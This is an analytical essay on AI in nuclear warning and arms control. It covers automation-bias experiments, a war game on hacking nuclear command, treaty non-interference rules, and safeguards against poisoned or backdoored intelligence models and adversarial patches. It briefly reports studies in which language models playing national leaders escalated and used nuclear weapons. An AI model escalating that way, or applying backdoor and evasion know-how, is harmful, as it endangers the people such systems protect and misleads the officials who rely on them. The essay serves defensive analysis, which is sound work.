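A well-known story about the 1979 alarm may be wrong. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described being woken by a telephone call about it, but notes by his military assistant, published in 2020, raise the possibility that Brzezinski had confused two alarms.

No one is known to have tampered with the warning equipment in any of these cases, so the people who looked for an innocent explanation were right to do so. Officers who learn from these cases may come to expect an innocent explanation, and a saboteur could exploit that by making an attack on the sensors look like a broken relay or a bad chip.

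## Experiments and war games on how people respond

Experimenters can give hundreds of people the same problem and vary a single detail, such as whether advice comes from a person or a machine. Nobody can do this with the Cold War cases, in which each officer faced the alarm once. However, the stakes in experiments are imaginary, and few participants would ever make such decisions in real life.

### Too much trust in a machine, and too little

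Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It contributed to two accidents in 2003, when the American Patriot air-defence system's automatic identification failed and the system killed three people. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. The crew of the USS Vincennes made this error in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner despite correct data from the ship's combat system.

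*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both errors among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

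Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. How much they relied on the AI depended on their background in it, which Horowitz and Kahn scored from quiz questions, programming experience and general familiarity. With other factors held constant, people with the least background changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after advice from the AI. The rate was 25 percent for people with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while those who know more also know its limits.

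These percentages show how often people changed their minds, which was sometimes the right thing to do. The drop among the highest scorers is uncertain because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to take advice, so some of what looks like excessive trust in AI may be sensible.

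Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In rounds where the AI was wrong and participants could have seen this for themselves, the survey group followed its advice about 18 percent of the time and the cadets about 8 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets made only 20 such mistakes, so their true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 12 percent.

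Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful. But when the researchers analysed the cadets and the public together, AI background did not predict these mistakes, which counts against exposure to AI as an explanation. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier.

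The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably inflated because it counts participants who kept their first answer after correct advice, apparently including those whose first answer already agreed with the AI. It is therefore weak evidence that people trust machines too little much more often than too much. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of rounds, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The paper's total of 1,592 is close to that, and it should have been much lower if the paper had left out rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed.

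A tampered intelligence model would be harder to catch than the AI in this experiment. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their count of mistakes because participants couldn't check the advice by eye, but an officer reading a report about a hidden launcher usually can't check it by eye either. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. A backdoor that hides launchers would cause this kind of error.

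A model with a well-made backdoor is consistently accurate until someone presents the trigger, and that good record could make its users more prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

### Teams that know they can be hacked

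Even before anything has gone wrong, leaders may know that a rival could sabotage their systems. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, says current thinking about hacking and nuclear war is full of contradictory assumptions. One theory is that a state whose nuclear command is open to attack will fire early, while it still can. Another is that uncertainty will make it hold back.

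*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested these theories in a war game with 580 players, 71 percent of them American. More than half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six had worked on nuclear issues. They formed 115 teams of four to six, each playing the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it had invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and was considering using them first.

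Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four scenarios. Each team learned whether it had an exploit, a way to break into the enemy's nuclear command system (NC3), and whether the enemy had the same exploit against it. The exploit would probably work, and it would stop the other side launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
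|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| An exploit and a weakness | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | None to use | None to use | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None to use | None to use | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second about ten did, and all of them had an exploit. If the four groups were about the same size and the exploit made no difference, the chance that all of these teams would have one is less than 1 in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is only about three teams and could easily be luck, as could the differences in nuclear alert.

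Fear of being hacked did not lead teams to fire first, and no written plan gave it as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had only a weakness, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the argument that a vulnerable state will strike early. But the weakness threatened the team's ability to send orders, and the game did not test how a state acts when it believes its rival has found its launchers.

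The exploit seems to have made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans for attacking the enemy's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included hacking NC3, and 19 of the 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Just over 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players thought hacking was less likely to escalate the conflict than other attacks because it was covert, though the victim might well disagree.

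These results also support the argument that an implant's owner comes under pressure to use it as a crisis worsens. In the first scenario, some teams held back because they were vulnerable themselves. In the second, that vulnerability no longer restrained them, and several teams attacked because they feared the enemy would do the same to them.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were overconfident. The descriptions of the exploit and the weakness used nearly identical words, yet players tended to trust their own exploit and assume they could repair their own systems. The game's design may have contributed, because an exploit gave a team something to do, while a team with a weakness read that it was unclear how to fix it.

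Some teams responded to their weakness by giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or by planning to automate the launch. One told its commanders to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3. Under that order, a breakdown like the one that cut SAC's lines in 1961 could have led to a nuclear launch. Schneider and colleagues quote several such plans but don't report how many teams made them, so the game doesn't show how common this response is.

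The designers made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, because they wanted to test the worst case. Each team played alone and made one plan per scenario, so players never saw how an enemy reacted, and they never lost any of their own systems. The game is therefore evidence about how people plan when they know they could be hacked, which may be quite different from how they would react if their systems failed. The game was about disabling nuclear command, so no team had to decide whether a satellite picture or an AI's report was false.

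Some researchers have used language models instead of people to play the leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight imaginary countries, and found that all five tended to escalate and occasionally used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported in 2026 that three newer models used tactical nuclear weapons in almost every game they played against each other. These results are weak evidence of what a president would do, because models have no country to lose and may behave differently after an update or a change in their instructions. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 200 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions, and telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive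 sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. The results matter most if officers ask such models for advice, because the advice could push real people towards escalation.

### Judging an opponent who has automated its weapons

Some teams in the war game hoped that automation would deter the enemy. The idea is that a leader may shrink from carrying out a nuclear threat, while a machine will do what it was programmed to do. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automation makes a threat more frightening, using two samples of the British public and 117 members of the UK Parliament.

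Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. At first President Putin only warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In a second version he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if it did. This threat left the launch decision either to Putin or to an AI system that would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack. The roughly 1,860 members of the public each read one form of the threat, and the members of Parliament read both in random order.

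In the first public sample, people put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic. Twenty percent strongly opposed defying Putin when the launch was automatic, compared with 11 percent when he kept control. People also put the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher when it was automatic. Part of this may have come from the wording, which told people that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line for the second sample. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

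The members of Parliament put the chance of Russia carrying out its threat at about 39 percent whether or not the system was automated. Even so, they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying Putin when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought that backing down from one would be easier to explain to voters. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Several nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear launches, but this result suggests that automation could give a state some advantage in a confrontation.

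Unlike the public, the members of Parliament saw little difference in the risk of an accident, putting it at 28 percent with automation and 26 percent without. Schwartz and Horowitz think the members may have had more faith in the testing of such a system. But testing can't rule out a deliberate attempt to fool the sensors. If leaders share this view of accidents, they may underestimate the danger of interfering with the satellites or radars that an opponent's automated system relies on.

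The experiments did not cover such interference. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, leaders would have to decide whether to believe that report, and Russia would have a reason to fake evidence for it. Survey answers about a war in 2030 are also a weak guide to how people would vote in a real one, and people in other countries may see automation differently.

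### Warning people about tampering

None of these experiments gave people AI advice with a warning that an enemy might have altered it. The closest warning, in the aircraft task, was that the adviser was "still undergoing testing". Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The young members of the public changed theirs about 11.5 percent of the time in both cases. The paper's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the percentages. Among all 9,000 people in the original survey, the label changed the rate by slightly less than two percentage points.

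Trained officers might therefore respond to a warning of tampering that other people would ignore. But these rates combine good and bad advice, so they don't show whether the cadets became better at telling the two apart or took less advice overall.

Suppose a model contradicts an analyst's first judgement 100 times, and its reports are correct in 95 cases and false because of tampering in five. An analyst who follows the model 80 percent of the time accepts four of the five false reports. If a general warning halves that rate to 40 percent for correct and false reports alike, the analyst rejects two more false reports but also 38 more correct ones. With a warning that named the suspect sensor or the affected dates, the analyst would reject far fewer correct reports, but the victim of a well-hidden backdoor would seldom know enough to give one.

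Warnings may affect leaders differently from analysts. An analyst who distrusts a model can ask for another picture, but a cabinet that distrusts its command system may look for a way to do without it. In the war game, most players became more cautious when they learned of a weakness, but some were ready to pass the decision to a junior commander or a machine.

A rival could also exploit such doubts by falsely claiming to have poisoned a model. If officers reacted to a believable claim as the cadets did to an untested adviser, the model would change their minds only slightly more than half as often.

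## Treaty rules, political commitments and technical safeguards

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to count each other's missiles. Later treaties renewed the promise, but the last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and China has never made such a promise.

### The ban on interference

The two 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers and missile defences. The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors, so each side had to rely on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which the agreements called "national technical means of verification". Each side agreed to use these systems in line with international law, not to interfere with the other's, and not to deliberately conceal anything the other side needed to see to verify compliance.

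Treaties of 1979, 1987 and 1991 kept the rule and added to it. The 1991 treaty, START, banned any practice that denied the other side full access to telemetry, the flight data a missile transmits during a test, according to a State Department summary quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. The New START treaty, signed in 2010, replaced this ban with an exchange of telemetry on up to five launches a year.

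*Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the official US explanation of the treaty, says a party may not "destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere with" the other's systems. The treaty also banned concealment, with large exceptions. The ban didn't apply to covers at bases for long-range missiles or to shelters against the weather, so Russia could lawfully camouflage the Yars launchers near Novosibirsk. But neither side could hide its missiles or launchers at test ranges.

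The public record of compliance is fairly good, and most of the known disputes were about concealment. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that the United States had put over missile silos during construction. In 1977 the United States complained about a large net over a Soviet test launcher, and the Soviet Union later removed the net. In 1975 intense infrared light from the Soviet Union reached American satellites, and newspapers reported that Soviet lasers might be blinding them. This was the most serious suspicion, but US analysts traced the light to large fires along broken gas pipelines.

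### What lapsed in February 2026

New START limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. It also required inspections, data exchanges and notices when weapons were moved. For example, each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so the other side knew when to point its satellites there. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, so much of this stopped before the treaty expired.

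A few older rules remain. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, note that the United States and Russia were still announcing missile launches to each other under a 1988 agreement. The 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests also bans interference and appears to still be in force, but it protects only the systems used to check that treaty. A US-Soviet agreement of 1971, which has no end date, requires each side to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its own missile-warning systems or related communications if this could create a risk of nuclear war. That is close to what a state would need if it found an intruder in its warning network, but the agreement doesn't forbid the interference itself.

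New START's non-interference rule probably covered data links, because jamming a satellite's downlink stops it from sending back the images needed for verification. Whether the rule covered software is less clear. The American explanation of the treaty defines national technical means as systems that collect information, while an AI model on the ground sorts information already collected. A lawyer could argue that the phrase "otherwise interfere" covers poisoning the model, but the explanation mentions neither software nor AI, and no public dispute settled the question.

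The old rules would also have been hard to apply to evasion attacks. A pattern on a launcher's roof that fools a model but not a person might not have counted as concealment. Even if it had, the exception for covers might have permitted it at a missile base.

### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The published statement was narrower and covered the decision but not the warning systems that inform it.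 It was also a political statement and included no way to check that either side complied.

The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) describes a "loose consensus" that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. But a government can follow that principle and still start a war because of a corrupted model. For example, a poisoned model might wrongly show that a dozen of a rival's launchers have left their garrison. If an analyst accepts the result and a general briefs the president, who then orders an attack, people will have made every decision, but based on false information.

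The 2022 wording comes closest to dealing with this because it includes actions that inform a decision. But it doesn't list the critical actions, and an analyst's approval of a model's output after a second or two could count as human involvement. A more useful promise would require anyone briefing a leader on a possible nuclear attack to say which findings came from a model and whether a person had checked them against the original data. A state could adopt that rule without having to verify that its rivals had done the same.

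### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Interest in talks revived in spring 2026, when both governments were alarmed by how well Anthropic's Mythos model could break into computer systems.

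In late September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the text. The American version refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese to "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

Neither version defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A likely case would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without being ordered to. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident affecting nuclear command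 should reach both leaders quickly.

The channel was still being set up in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese summary reported in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but that promise was not an announcement that the channel was open.

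It is also unclear whether the channel would cover military intelligence. The first AI dialogue took place within US-China trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and the American official most closely associated with the channel is the Treasury secretary. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might be used instead for a call about a blinded satellite.

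The channel would be most useful after an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a stray AI agent was not part of a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent accidentally entered an archive of Chinese satellite pictures during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington could call at once, explain what the agent was and offer its activity logs. The logs would matter more than the call, because a saboteur would give the same explanation. The channel would help little with deliberate sabotage, since neither the attacker nor the victim may want to report it.

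### Replacing inspectors with satellites

Morić and Korda propose that the United States and Russia keep New START's limits and check compliance from space. The closest precedent is the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), signed in 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence instead of inspections. In January 2025, the State Department said it had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above New START's limits, although inspectors had not visited for years.

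The proposal goes further than non-interference, because each side would show its weapons to the other's satellites, an approach Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means". To check whether a silo contained a missile, the inspecting side would choose the silo and a time, and the owner would open the lid as a satellite passed. Commercial pictures with 30-centimetre pixels may not be sharp enough to show whether a missile is inside. Government satellites can take sharper pictures, as Trump revealed in 2019 when he posted a secret image of an Iranian launch site with a resolution of about ten centimetres.

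AI would be used mainly at air bases and storage sites. Radar satellites would watch an air base in all weather, and a model would find, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct an optical satellite to read codes painted on the aircraft. Missile trucks could have similar codes or simpler markings, which crews could remove before patrols.

At a warhead store, software would compare radar echoes from two passes by their phase, the point in its cycle at which each wave returned. If a lorry has driven over the ground between passes, the phases no longer match, even when an ordinary image shows nothing. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them to make such traces clearer. AI would alert inspectors to unusual activity.

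The method can't distinguish a nuclear warhead from a dummy, but it can set an upper limit on the number of warheads by counting the cones on top of an uncovered missile. It also can't catch every small violation, since a state could put an inflatable fake in a silo or move a few warheads between satellite passes. Large-scale cheating would be much harder. If each hidden launcher had an independent 3 percent chance of discovery in a year, inspectors would have about a 9 percent chance of finding at least one launcher out of three, and a 95 percent chance of finding at least one out of a hundred. But a single disguise that reliably fooled the model could hide all hundred, so inspectors would still need to examine some pictures themselves.

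A treaty would partly solve the shortage of labelled pictures, because each side would display and identify its bombers. But the labels would come from the state under inspection, which could show an unusual version of a bomber for years so that the other side's model learned to recognise the wrong features. That state would also be allowed to paint its aircraft with markings that it knew a model would analyse, giving it an opportunity to design an adversarial patch. Sara Al-Sayed studies the related problem of how bias in training data could distort the interpretation of data on nuclear forces (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Sara Al-Sayed*).

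Even without sabotage, a model that checked 700 missiles and bombers every day and got one in a thousand checks wrong would produce about 255 false reports of violations a year. A false alarm in a secret search may remain unresolved, but under a treaty the inspecting side could ask the owner to roll the launcher out for the next satellite. Morić and Korda regard a refusal to clarify as a better sign of cheating than most inspections provide. They also want to use commercial pictures as evidence, since a government could publish them without revealing what its secret satellites can do. Forged images would be a risk unless both sides could trace each picture to the satellite that took it.

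UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes that a state could do some of this without a partner by voluntarily limiting its deployed missiles, making a cryptographically protected declaration and periodically showing empty silos to satellites. One way to make the declaration is to publish a scrambled list of which silos are empty. The state could later reveal any single entry, and outsiders could check that it had not changed the list, without learning the other entries.

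*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) raises the main objection, that research on new monitoring technology tends to stress transparency and neglect the security risks. A model that counts missile trucks for a treaty can also help plan an attack on them. The danger is smaller for trucks in a garrison whose location the rival already knows than for trucks on patrol, which Morić and Korda's plan would not monitor. But the labelled pictures could still improve a rival's model for wartime searches.

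### Engineering safeguards

A state can also protect its own intelligence without anyone's agreement. Each of the main safeguards deals with a different kind of failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent types of sensor | A disguise, cloud or jammer that defeats one sensor | The same model may process both sensors' data |
| Data provenance | Someone alters a picture or label after collection | The camera may have recorded a decoy |
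| Separate models | A backdoor or blind spot in one model | Both may have learned from the same data |
| Fallback to manual analysis | A model that fails or that nobody trusts any more | There may be too few practised analysts |
| Separate nuclear and conventional warning | An attack on conventional intelligence that also weakens nuclear warning | The attacker may not know or believe that they are separate |

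Data provenance is a record of where each item came from and who has changed it. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including Britain's and Australia's, published guidance called *AI Data Security*, which recommends digital signatures and a log that people can add to but not rewrite. To sign a satellite picture, software first turns it into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The satellite's computer signs the hash with a secret key, and analysts can later check that the picture matches the signature. The signature should also cover the time the picture was taken, or an intruder could pass off an old picture as new. The guidance also warns of drift, in which real data gradually stops resembling the training data, as happened when Maven's models were used on snowy scenes in Ukraine.

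Separate models help only if they make different mistakes. If two models each miss 10 percent of disguised launchers and their errors are independent, about 1 percent of the launchers will escape both. If half of each model's misses have a shared cause, such as a poisoned set of pictures that both developers bought, about 5 percent will escape both. Developers should therefore use different training pictures and different base models, which is expensive because labelled pictures of nuclear forces are scarce.

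Manual analysis is the only safeguard in the table that works when every model is suspect, but people have to practise it. Analysts could practise in peacetime by checking a random sample of images in which the model found nothing. Suppose a backdoor hides 20 launchers among a million image tiles. At the pace of the reviewers in Cannaday and colleagues' search, one person could check 10,000 random tiles in three hours and 20 minutes, and that sample would have about an 18 percent chance of including at least one of the launchers. Repeating this every day for a week would raise the chance to about 75 percent. That would be enough to discover the backdoor in peacetime, but probably too slow in a crisis.

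Separating nuclear from conventional warning systems would reduce the danger of entanglement. A state could reserve some satellites for nuclear warning and tell its rivals which ones, so that an enemy fighting a conventional war could leave them alone. This is expensive, and it conflicts with the advice to compare many sources, since a fully separate system has fewer. As a compromise, a one-way link could carry data from conventional sensors to the nuclear system. False data could still come in this way, so officers would have to label all data from the link as less trustworthy.

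### Rules that rivals can't check

A new ban on interference could cover software explicitly, but a state could not easily tell whether its rival was obeying. It would usually notice jamming or a laser, though it might misjudge the cause, as happened with the pipeline fires. Tampering with a model may leave no visible trace, and a state that suspected it could not realistically ask to inspect its rival's hacking units. Governments may also resist a ban because they want to keep spying on each other, which requires the same kind of break-in.

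A ban would still have some value because it could let each side take a suspicious event to a joint commission before deciding that it was an attack, as the old treaties did. It would work best if it named a few systems that everyone has reason to protect, such as early-warning satellites and their ground stations, and prohibited any access to them, whether for spying or sabotage. States would be most likely to break the ban in wartime, when they would gain most from doing so, but it might last through the early days of a crisis.

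Secrecy also prevents rivals from testing their models together, since neither would hand over its launcher-finding model. They could instead build a model only for treaty monitoring and train it on pictures both had agreed to share. Each side could then search the model for backdoors, but could also use its copy to design markings that fooled it. People could count declared weapons without a model. At the pace of those same reviewers, one analyst could glance at one picture each of 700 missiles and bombers in 14 minutes, though reading the codes would take longer and submarines at sea could not be counted until they returned to port.
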